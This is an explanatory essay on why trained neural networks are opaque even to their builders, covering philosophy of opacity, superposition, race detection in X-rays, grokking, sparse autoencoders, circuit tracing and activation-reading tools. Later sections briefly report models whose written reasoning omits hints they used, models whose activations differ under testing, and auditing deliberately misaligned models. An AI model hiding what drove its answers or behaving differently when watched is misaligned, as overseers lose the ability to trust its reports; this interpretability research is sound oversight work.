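He also defines a stronger notion, in which a process is *essentially* opaque to a person if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements. Humphreys thinks that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to human beings, because no one could examine and justify every step of such long calculations. Zednik takes "impossible" in a practical sense that depends on how much time, money and computing power people have. On that reading, better tools could make fewer things essentially opaque, though this doesn't settle whether they could ever remove all opacity.

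Both definitions mention a person, and Zednik adds that the person's purpose matters too. His example is a program that estimates how risky a loan would be. The clerk who types in an applicant's income and date of birth needs to know what to enter and which number to pass on. The applicant wants to know why the bank turned him down. A regulator wants to know whether the program discriminates unlawfully, and the engineer who built it wants to know what to change when it makes a mistake. The program can be transparent to the clerk but opaque to the engineer because the engineer needs to know more. Knowing the program's parameters wouldn't help most of these people, and the applicant would learn nothing from a printout of them.

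Someone who only wants to know whether to rely on a program may not need to look inside it. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that astronomers can sometimes show that an opaque method is reliable by checking its results against independent ones. Opacity is a lack of explanation, and an opaque program can still be dependable.

### Where opacity comes from

*How the machine thinks* (2016), by Jenna Burrell, distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company or government may keep its algorithm secret. People may lack the technical skill to read it. Or the opacity may come from how machine learning works and the scale at which people use it.

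Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets secrecy and lack of skill aside and asks what a skilled person with full access might still not know. She distinguishes three levels:

- **The algorithm:** the general rules by which the system turns an input into an output.
- **The code:** how the program carries out those rules. Cosmologists relied on two standard software packages without knowing that there were coding errors, until a team compared the results of the two.
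- **The run:** what happened on a particular machine with particular data. Cosmic rays can corrupt the data in a telescope that hangs from a balloon, and nobody could discover this by reading the code.

Knowing a system at one level doesn't guarantee knowing it at another. Creel also points out that a machine learning system involves at least two algorithms, the one that guides training and the one that training produces. A person can know the training algorithm perfectly and still hardly know the one it produces.

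Four cases show how the two schemes fit together.

| Case | Source of the opacity | What the person doesn't know | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret credit score, seen by an applicant | Secrecy | Algorithm, code and run | Publishing the formula |
| A badly written program, seen by its programmers | Size and disorder | The algorithm as it now is, and much of how the code works | Rewriting the program |
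| A published model, seen by a layman | Lack of skill, and the method itself | Algorithm, code and run, though the files are public | Study, up to a point |
| The same model, seen by its builder | The method itself | The learned algorithm | Research into what the network does |

The badly written program doesn't fit Burrell's scheme very well, because nobody keeps it secret, its programmers are skilled, and it needn't involve machine learning. Creel discusses climate models, which grow over the years as scientists add parts for oceans, ice and vegetation. To make the parts run together, programmers add patches that have no basis in climate theory, and eventually it becomes hard to say which algorithm the whole program follows. Doboszewski and Elder likewise argue that simulations of the hot gas around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy are opaque to the scientists who work with them.

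So people could fail to understand their own programs even before neural networks were common. But somebody wrote each patch in the climate model for a reason, whereas nobody chose the value of any particular parameter in Gemma. A layman who studied machine learning for long enough would end up in the same position as the builders, able to read all the code but unable to say how the trained model reaches its answers.

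### Turing's ignorant teacher

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, expected this more than 70 years ago. Turing (1950) estimated that sixty programmers might need fifty years to write a program that could pass for a person in conversation. As a faster method, he proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, partly through rewards and punishments. He had already taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

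Turing thought an important feature of a learning machine was that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though the teacher might still be able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer tries to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment.

Turing also asked how learning could change a machine's rules if those rules should already describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that learning changes only less ambitious rules, which hold for a time, and he compared the permanent ones to the Constitution of the United States. In a modern network, the builders write the training procedure, gradient descent, which stays the same throughout training while it changes the parameters.

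Developers now talk much as Turing expected. In 2023 OpenAI introduced a study of the units inside one of its older models by saying that people do not understand how language models work. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in April 2025 that when such a system summarises a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it chooses one word over another. He called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. That may be too strong, since doctors used aspirin for a long time without knowing how it worked. A company may also gain from an air of mystery or use it as an excuse, so developers' statements matter less than the reasons for thinking they are true.

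### Is a network transparent mathematics?

The argument that builders are not exempt from opacity has four premises:

1. Builders write the procedure that trains the model, not the function that comes out of it.
2. A person can see every parameter without knowing what the parameters do together.
3. A network spreads what it has learned over many parameters, and each parameter serves several purposes, so nobody can read them one at a time.
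4. Training can reach many different solutions, so knowing the procedure and the data doesn't tell a builder which one it reached.

If this is right, builders lack facts they would need to explain what their models do, which is what opacity means.

An obvious reply is that a neural network is completely transparent mathematics. It consists of multiplications, additions and a simple fixed function. Anyone who has the parameters can see the network more completely than any neuroscientist has seen a brain. They can calculate its output for any input and show every step to anyone who asks why the network gave that output.

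**The procedure and the function.** Determining a function isn't the same as knowing it. A defender of this reply can object to the first premise that the builders did determine the function, because they chose the design, the data and the training procedure, and once the random numbers and hardware details are also fixed, only one set of parameters can result. But this doesn't show that they know the function. Someone who types two long numbers into a calculator also determines their product, and still has to look at the display to learn it.

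Builders also determine less of a model's content than they used to. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives an example from psychiatry. Researchers who wanted a program to classify brain scans used to ask a psychiatrist which measurements mattered, such as the thickness of the cortex, and then give those measurements to the program. A modern network can take the raw image and construct its own measurements, which may not correspond to anything in psychiatry. Humphreys concluded in later work that the computer, rather than people, builds the representations inside such a network. Ratti thinks Humphreys was too pessimistic about what this means for science, because scientists still control other important parts of the process. That seems fair, but scientists can control those parts and still not know what the network's measurements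 are.

**Seeing and knowing.** The second premise is where the reply fails most clearly. Consider a network that takes two temperatures, *x* and *y*, and has two units and six parameters:

- Unit 1 calculates 1 × *x* − 1 × *y*, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative.
- Unit 2 calculates −1 × *x* + 1 × *y*, and does the same.
- The output is 1 × unit 1 + 1 × unit 2.

When the temperatures are 7 and 4, the units give 3 and 0, and the output is 3. When they are 4 and 7, the units give 0 and 3, and the output is again 3. The network calculates how far apart the two temperatures are. Most readers will have had to work this out or be told, although they could see all six parameters from the start, none of which is about distance. What the network does follows from its parameters, but a person can see them all and still not know it.

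This takes a minute to discover in a model with six parameters. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion arithmetic operations to produce a single token. A person who did one operation a second for eight hours a day would need about 1,500 years to do the same, and even then she probably wouldn't know why the model produced that token rather than another. Creel makes the same point about image classifiers. Somebody who traced every unit's response could predict how a network would label a picture, but still wouldn't know why it labelled pictures correctly or how much each unit contributed.

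A model's builders have limited time, so being able to calculate something about the model is not as good as knowing it. The two would be the same only for an observer with unlimited time, who could also work out perfect chess from the rules.

### Features that share units

The six-parameter network is easy to understand partly because each unit has its own role, which is often not true in larger networks. Researchers use the word *feature* for a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. A network can store more features than it has units, an arrangement called *superposition*, so we can't expect to find one unit for each feature.

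Suppose that a network has two units to spare and three features to track: whether a text is about frost, whether it is in French, and whether it is about chess. With one unit per feature, it would have to ignore one of them. Instead it can use both units for all three (these units can hold negative numbers):

| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Frost | 1 | 0 |
| French | −0.5 | 0.87 |
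| Chess | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A unit in the next layer can detect frost by taking 1 × unit 1 + 0 × unit 2 and replacing negative results with zero. This gives 1 for a text about frost and 0 for the others. A second unit can detect French with the weights −0.5 and 0.87, which give about 1 for a French text and about −0.5 for frost and chess, which is then replaced with zero. A third can detect chess in the same way with the weights −0.5 and −0.87, so the network has fitted three features into units 1 and 2.

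The drawback is that the features interfere with each other. If a text is about frost and also in French, the values add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and each feature registers at only half strength. If all three features are present, the values cancel out and the network detects none of them. Superposition therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together.

Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2022 that small networks do learn such arrangements. They trained networks to pass five features of differing importance through two units. The networks kept only the two most important features when all five were almost always present, but stored all five, spaced out like the corners of a pentagon, when each was rare. Most things a text can be about are rare, so large language models probably do the same on a much greater scale.

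In the example, the first unit goes up for frost and down for both French and chess, so someone who studied only that unit would find no sensible idea that it corresponds to. Switching off the second unit to stop the network responding to French would also damage its handling of chess. This is one reason Zednik's engineers may know every parameter and still lack the knowledge they need. He notes that many networks represent abstract properties of their surroundings in ways that don't map neatly onto individual parameters.

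A defender of transparent mathematics can correctly point out that the overlap itself is visible, and researchers have methods for untangling it. The third premise describes how large networks tend to turn out, not a law for all networks. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, accept that some small models may be transparent. They also note a practical obstacle, that developers may replace a large model before anyone has finished examining it.

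### Two kinds of opacity in a trained network

The fourth premise, about different solutions, is trivially true because swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of parameters but not what the network does. A layer of 1,000 units can be ordered in about 10²⁵⁶⁷ ways, but this means only that lists of parameters are a poor way to compare networks. More importantly, training can also produce networks that behave differently, and builders often can't foresee which they will get.

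A defender of the transparency reply could say that what might have happened hardly matters, since the builders have the actual model on their disks. The point is fair but limited. The fourth premise shows that builders can't substitute reasoning from the recipe for examining the model. It doesn't show that they fail to understand the model they have.

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish two kinds of opacity that a builder may face. *Prediction opacity* means not understanding which patterns a trained model uses to reach its outputs. *Learning opacity* means not understanding how training arrived at the model's parameters. Other philosophers have drawn similar distinctions under other names, but mostly write about the finished model. Stein and Raidl concentrate on training and trace its opacity to three properties it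 shares with complicated natural systems such as the weather.

**Sensitivity to the starting point.** In a formula that biologists use for the size of an animal population, a small change in the starting size can lead to a very different result. Each generation's size, as a fraction of the maximum, is 4 × *x* × (1 − *x*), where *x* is the size of the previous generation. A population that starts at 0.51 is at about 0.530 after ten generations, while one that starts at 0.52 is at about 0.996. Hardly anyone could guess either result without doing the calculation, even though everyone can see the whole formula.

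Training starts from random parameters, and how widely they are spread can greatly affect how well a network learns. Stein and Raidl cite experiments from 2010 in which changing only the spread altered a network's error rate on new examples by up to 12 percentage points, and others from 2015 in which a network learned with one spread but failed to learn at all with another. They say that choosing a good starting method is still often guesswork. But the same researchers who ran those experiments also worked out mathematically which spread should stop signals from fading as they pass through the layers, and developers now routinely use their formulas. Studying training can therefore remove at least part of this source of opacity.

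**Feedback.** How training changes one parameter depends on all the others, which are changing too. In the frost model, when *a* was 0.5 and *b* was 0, the slope for *a* was 24, so training lowered *a*. If *b* had been −3, the forecast would have been exactly right, the slope would have been zero, and *a* would have stayed the same. With only two parameters, a formula can give the best values directly. Nobody has a usable formula of this kind for a large network, so researchers run experiments and generalise from them, which brings the usual problems of experimental science. Stein and Raidl report complaints that machine learning researchers often design experiments to favour the result they want, measure little except performance, and leave important concepts vague. Other teams have failed to reproduce some of the findings.

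**Sensitivity to the data.** A network has to respond to its data to learn, but it can also respond to the order in which it sees them. In 2009 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues taught a network to sort pictures into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. How well it did on new pictures depended on whether it saw easy ones first, such as squares and circles, and on when the researchers switched to harder ones. In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang changed a single training picture too slightly for anyone to notice, even a builder inspecting it, and the trained model gave different answers for 16 out of 30 test pictures. They had designed the change to have this effect, and a random one would normally do far less.

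Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity comes from the structure of training, not from a lack of access or the limits of human minds. They are clearly right about access, because builders can keep an exact record of everything that happens in training, while weather forecasters never have exact measurements of the atmosphere. Their claim about human minds is harder to accept. They say that someone understands training in a practical sense if she can foresee its rough results without calculating them and so can steer it. But what someone can foresee depends on the person, so the difficulty people have comes from their own limits as well as from the structure of training, as Humphreys's definition would suggest.

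### Race in X-rays

A well-documented case of prediction opacity began when researchers found that some programs for reading chest X-rays were more likely to miss disease in Black patients than in White ones, even though the programs received only the images. One possible reason was that the programs could detect a patient's race from an X-ray, which most radiologists thought nearly impossible.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, tested this directly. They took about 680,000 chest X-rays from three collections, covering about 209,000 patients, and trained standard networks to predict whether a patient had reported being Asian, Black or White. They treated race as a social category, not a biological one, and noted that people differ more genetically within races than between them.

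They measured accuracy on the same scale as the pneumonia researchers, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A score of 0.97 for Black patients means that, given a random Black patient and a random one who is not Black, the network rates the Black patient as more likely to be Black 97 times in 100. The networks scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on new pictures from the collection they had trained on, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on pictures from the other collections. Networks could also identify race from CT scans of the chest, X-rays of the neck and, less accurately, mammograms.

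The team then tested one explanation after another for how the networks predicted race. They mostly checked whether a suspected clue was enough to predict race by itself, or whether the networks could still predict race without it.

| Possible explanation | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Body build | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Different diseases | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | At most 0.61 |
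| Several such factors at once | Combine age, sex, disease and body build | At most 0.65 |
| Denser bones | Remove the brightest parts of the picture | Still 0.94 to 0.96 |

The networks also did well on patients whose X-rays showed no disease, and when all the pictures came from one hospital or one type of machine. But the team couldn't check whether some bone remained visible after they removed the brightest parts. And when they trained a network on a collection in which every group had the same mix of diseases, its score dropped to 0.75. Balancing a collection usually means discarding pictures, so the network may just have had less to learn from, but disease could have played some part.

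The team also couldn't find which part of each X-ray mattered. They divided each image into nine squares, and removing any one of them had little effect on the networks' performance. In most cases the networks did almost as well with a single square as with the whole image. The team also filtered out the broad shapes and left only the finest detail, until the radiologists among them could no longer tell that they were looking at an X-ray, and the networks still performed well. Gichoya and colleagues had the images, the code and all the parameters, but they reported that they couldn't isolate the features responsible.

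Researchers have since found part of the answer. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites work that found view position to be a major contributor. Technicians usually X-ray a standing patient from behind, but often do it from the front if the patient is too ill to stand. If hospitals do this more often with one group than another, the angle is a clue to race that has nothing to do with anatomy. *RadDiff* (2026) presents a system that describes in words how two sets of medical images differ. The paper reports training a network on 15,000 chest X-rays, 5,000 from each group, and concludes that such networks rely largely on differences in how the images were taken and on other non-biological clues.

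Results from other kinds of medical data are mixed. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), networks could tell age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart but were much worse at race, and what they had learned didn't carry over well to another hospital. They seemed to be picking up known differences between the groups of patients. For mammograms, however, *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* (2024) reports a score of 0.95, well above the 0.81 that Gichoya's team had reached. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues found in *Bias in vital signs* (2025) that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

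View position plausibly explains part of the result for chest X-rays, but it isn't obvious how it would let a network succeed with one ninth of a picture. The networks are still partly opaque, though less so than in 2022.

The original question was whether programs that diagnose disease use race, and Gichoya and colleagues thought they appeared to. But a network that can be trained to recognise race need not use race to detect pneumonia. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods* reports that networks trained to detect a single disease contained about as much information about race as a network trained on ordinary photographs, which suggests that learning to diagnose had added little or none.

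## What people have recovered from trained models

Researchers can partly explain how networks detect race in X-rays. They can explain almost completely how one much smaller network does a kind of addition. The second explanation is the clearest success so far of *interpretability*, research into what a trained model has learned and how it uses it.

### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 = 37. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums and was tested on the rest. It received each number as a bare symbol, so nothing in its input showed that 50 comes after 49.

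The method it found resembles reading a clock. To add three hours to ten o'clock, turn the hand 300 degrees for the ten hours and another 90 for the three. The hand ends up at 390 degrees, which is the same position as 30 degrees, or one o'clock. The network does the same on a circle with 113 positions:

1. **Place the numbers on the circle.** It represents a number *n* by the cosine and sine of the angle *w* × *n*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The whole number *k* sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie.
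2. **Add the angles.** It uses a formula from school trigonometry, cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*, and the matching one for the sine.
3. **Score every possible answer.** For each candidate *c* it calculates cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The right answer gets 1, the highest possible score, because the remaining angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

With a single value of *k*, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For 100 + 50 with *k* = 14, the right answer, 37, scores 1, but 45 scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. If all five are weighted equally, 37 scores 5, while 45 scores about 1.4 and 38 about −2.

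The network learned to use trigonometry without anyone programming it in. Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from wave-like patterns in the network's parameters, then tested their account by changing the network. They replaced 433 of the 512 units in its middle layer with the formulas they thought these units were calculating. The loss rose by only 3 percent, and the network made no more mistakes than before. When they removed any one of the five waves from the output, the network performed much worse. When they removed everything except the five waves, the loss fell by 70 percent, so the part they hadn't explained was making the output slightly worse.

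Knowing the method also made the training easier to follow. The network first memorised its examples and failed on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it quickly learned to get nearly all new sums right, a late jump that researchers call *grokking*. Because the team knew which waves to look for, they could see the method growing gradually from about pass 1,400, long before the jump. The jump came when a rule that pushes parameters towards zero removed the memorised answers. This analysis removes much of the learning opacity for this network, but the team still couldn't have predicted when the jump would come. It also took a lot of work by hand, even though the network does only one kind of sum.

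### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks trained on this task don't all find the same method. They trained similar networks to add modulo 59 while holding constant the component that allows the clock method to multiply its inputs. These networks also placed numbers on a circle, but then took the point halfway between the two numbers being added.

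On a clock face, 1 and 3 add up to 4, as do 12 and 4, and 6 and 10. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie towards 2, and the midpoint of the third lies towards 8, on the same line through the centre. To find the sum, a network only has to work out which line the midpoint is closest to. The lines divide the circle into slices, hence the name "pizza".

Unlike the clock method, this method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. Their midpoint is then the centre, whatever their sum, so the network can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues left one network with a single circle, it got 32.8 percent of sums right, but with three circles it got 91.4 percent. Some networks used clocks and pizzas side by side, and others did something more complicated.

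The clock and pizza methods produce similar outputs. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the clock formula accounts for 81 percent of the variation in the output of an artificial pizza network, and the pizza formula does equally well on an artificial clock network. A researcher who considered only the clock formula might therefore mistake a pizza network for a clock. A better test is whether the score of the right answer changes with the distance between the two numbers, which should happen in a pizza network but not in a clock network.

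McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one strategy. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, an old result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, but less exactly, each wave narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only the right answer is in all the groups. The researchers found this pattern in networks with up to four layers.

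These findings don't overturn the account that Nanda and colleagues gave of their own network. Whether the clock and the pizza count as the same method depends on how much detail a description should keep. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives a formula for the parameters of an even simpler network, which makes that network about as transparent as a trained network can be.

### Sparse autoencoders

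Large language models are much harder, partly because of superposition, the storage of many features in the same units. The main tool for separating them again is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to describe the activations of the first. Researchers use it as follows:

1. They run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one layer.
2. They train the second network to rebuild each set of activations by adding together a few patterns from a long list. It learns the list as well, and pays a penalty for using many patterns at once.
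3. They look at the texts in which a pattern is strongest and give it a name, such as "French". A language model often does this part.
4. They strengthen or weaken the pattern inside the language model and see whether its output changes as the name suggests.

In the earlier example, two units stored frost as (1, 0), French as (−0.5, 0.87) and chess as (−0.5, −0.87). A French text about frost produces (0.5, 0.87), which matches none of the three. An autoencoder that has learned the three patterns can rebuild it as one part frost and one part French, and so recover both features.

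In 2024 Anthropic used this method to extract millions of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers increased that feature's activation enough, the model described itself as the bridge.

But Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training rewards an autoencoder only for rebuilding the activations. A list of patterns that meant nothing to anybody would be rewarded just as much if it rebuilt them equally well. People name the patterns afterwards, and usually check a name by testing whether it predicts when the pattern will be active in new text. A name can pass this check even if it only describes something that tends to appear alongside what the pattern responds to.

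### Tracing a single answer

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a study that used *circuit tracing* to examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from a question to an answer, which a list of its features doesn't show. They trained a substitute for part of the model that imitates what that part does but is built from features that are easier to read. For a given question, they could then graph which features contributed to which others and to the answer.

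Šekrst and Geld describe one of these cases. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The graph showed that a feature for Texas became active before the answer, which suggests that the model first worked out the state and then its capital. The researchers checked this by suppressing the Texas feature and putting one for California in its place, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, the swap should have had no such effect.

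Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they thought even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model did. A graph for a short prompt could take a person hours to understand. Each graph also describes the substitute model, so it applies to the real model only as far as the two work alike. The Dallas experiment partly addresses this concern, because the real model produced "Sacramento".

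### Models' accounts of their own reasoning

Asking a model how it reached an answer is much easier than tracing its computation, but its explanation may not match what it did. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two for 36 + 59. Their graph showed two processes running in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

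The model had probably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and learned to do addition separately, by predicting numbers. Its training gave it no reason to hide anything, but didn't require the explanation to match the calculation either. Psychologists have documented many cases in which people, too, sincerely give reasons for their behaviour that had nothing to do with it.

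Models that write out long reasoning before they answer also leave out some of what influenced the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to exam questions and looked at cases where a model had evidently used the hint. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning only about 25 percent of the time, and in DeepSeek R1's about 39 percent. Written reasoning is useful evidence about a model, but it can't replace examining the model's internal computation.

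### The setbacks of 2025

Sparse autoencoders had become popular by 2025, so researchers tested whether they beat simpler methods. The results were disappointing. In March, a team at Google DeepMind compared detectors for harmful requests. Simple probes on the raw activations worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of request that weren't in their training data, where detectors built from an autoencoder's features did noticeably worse. The team announced that it would give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The same year, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared ways of steering a model towards a topic and found that writing an instruction worked best and sparse autoencoders did much worse.

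Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, changing only the random starting point. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, but only 30 percent of them matched. If the autoencoders were simply finding features that the model had learned, many more should have matched.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a November survey of the field, describes a related problem with comparing a model before and after further training. A feature can look new in an autoencoder when the model has only started to represent an old one differently. The survey recommends treating such findings as hypotheses.

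Autoencoders are still useful despite these results, because they may turn up a feature that nobody expected, whereas a probe can only test for something a researcher has already thought of. But it now seems safer to regard an autoencoder's features as one convenient description of a model's activations than as the units the model itself uses.

### Putting activations into words

In much of the newest work, researchers try to turn activations directly into language. An early method, the logit lens, treats activations from the middle of a model as if they came from its last layer, to show which word the model would produce if it stopped there. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 successor, the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words the activations make more likely anywhere in the rest of the text, so it can pick up something the model is preparing to write later. In Claude Sonnet 4.5 it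 works best from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the layers. Its output is mostly noise in earlier layers, and in later ones it mostly repeats what the model is about to write. It also outputs only single tokens, so a long word that the model splits into several is hard to recognise.

In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) introduced *natural language autoencoders*, which produce whole phrases. Each consists of two adapted copies of the model under study, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser receives a set of activations and writes a short description. The reconstructor produces an approximation of the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the approximation is close to the original activations.

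This reward doesn't require the description to be true, or even to be in English. The developers therefore first trained the verbaliser on summaries written by Claude, then penalised it for drifting from that style. According to Šekrst and Geld, the reconstructions account for about 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations of three Claude models, at a single layer about two thirds of the way through each model.

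Their main objection is that a text can identify something without describing it. A number plate identifies one car among millions but gives no information about its engine. Similarly, a reconstructor could learn that a certain false sentence always goes with certain activations, and rebuild them perfectly from that sentence.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, has the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". The subtitle claims more than the evidence supports, although Anthropic warns that the descriptions of the model's activations can be wrong and checks important ones by other means. Some have held up well. Descriptions of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 kept treating an English-speaking user as Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the question but not the answer.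 In another case, the model was writing a rhyming couplet, and the description mentioned a plan to end the line with "rabbit". When the researchers changed this to "mouse", rebuilt the activations from both versions and added the difference to the model, it ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

Other descriptions, such as that the model believed it was being tested, are harder to confirm. Experiments showed that the model's activations differed between tests and real use, but the difference could have been a response to artificial wording or a familiar exam format. Šekrst and Geld are right that these experiments can't distinguish such a response from a belief.

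In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers took texts whose writer's age group, historical period or native language they knew, and asked the model Qwen3-8B about these in 32 different wordings. For almost every wording, the model did better when it read descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when it read the text itself. This fits the earlier finding by Gekhman's team that models encode facts they don't state. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that AI agents were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model when they had such descriptions.

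In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about another model's activations. These oracles matched or beat earlier methods on tests of uncovering something hidden in a model. In one test, researchers train a secret word into a model that never writes it, and the oracle has to name the word. The oracle can't succeed just by working out what text the model was reading, because the word isn't in that text.

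Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, used the secret words to find out when to trust an oracle. If the investigator could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one worked best. If not, the best guide was how often the oracle gave the same answer in 20 attempts. Asking the oracle how confident it was gave no useful information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that can fail to report particular concepts even when the activations contain them, so a concept may be present even if an oracle doesn't mention it.

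The most worrying result is that a model used to describe another model's activations may reconstruct the text the other model was given and base its description on that text alone. Anyone could write such a description from the text, and it would contain no information about the other model's processing. Barez and colleagues cite studies that found this problem to be severe and widespread among existing methods. The descriptions are fluent and often useful as leads, but researchers still have to confirm them by a different method.

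### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

People can sometimes learn what a model has learned without fully understanding how it works. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many familiar chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, which was trained without human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, later looked for concepts that people didn't have and tried to teach them to some of the best players in the world.

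They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge, and assumed that it corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. To find new ones, they first collected positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero chooses a move by examining many possible continuations. For each position, the team compared the continuation it preferred with inferior ones, and looked for the simplest direction *v* that separated them:

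minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every move

Here *z*⁺ is the activations along the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ is those along an inferior one. The product *v* · *z* measures how strongly the concept is present. Minimising ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*, favours directions that involve few units. The resulting direction roughly represents something AlphaZero's preferred plan has more of than the alternatives. For plans that avoid something, the team reversed the inequality.

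Many of the directions found in this way were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the team used two filters.

**Teachability.** They found positions that illustrated each concept and gave them to a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20 percent of the time. They kept a concept only if training on some of its positions improved the student's performance on others more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts. The student learned the remaining ones quickly, reaching a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of training by self-play.

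To filter for novelty, the team ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild its direction more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1 percent, leaving fewer than 18 of every 1,000 original candidates. The test measures novelty only indirectly, because a plan that grandmasters know well but rarely get to play might also pass.

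The first version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names the four grandmasters who took part as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first chose moves without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

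| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 percent to 47 percent. One concept combined small improvements in piece placement with a long-term sacrifice. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to draw a pawn forward to attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the enemy king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work, which justified the apparent waste of a move. The grandmaster missed AlphaZero's idea in all four of the first puzzles on this concept and found it in two of the four new ones.

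Another concept involved taking space instead of winning back lost material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles, but in a later puzzle considered AlphaZero's move and rejected it. Players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they had learned.

The study is too small to prove much. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If the ten that changed had each been equally likely to go up or down, eight or more would have gone up about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. Eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles give a standard error of at least 0.3 by the usual formula. The average gain would still be larger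 than most people would attribute to chance, but by a much smaller margin.

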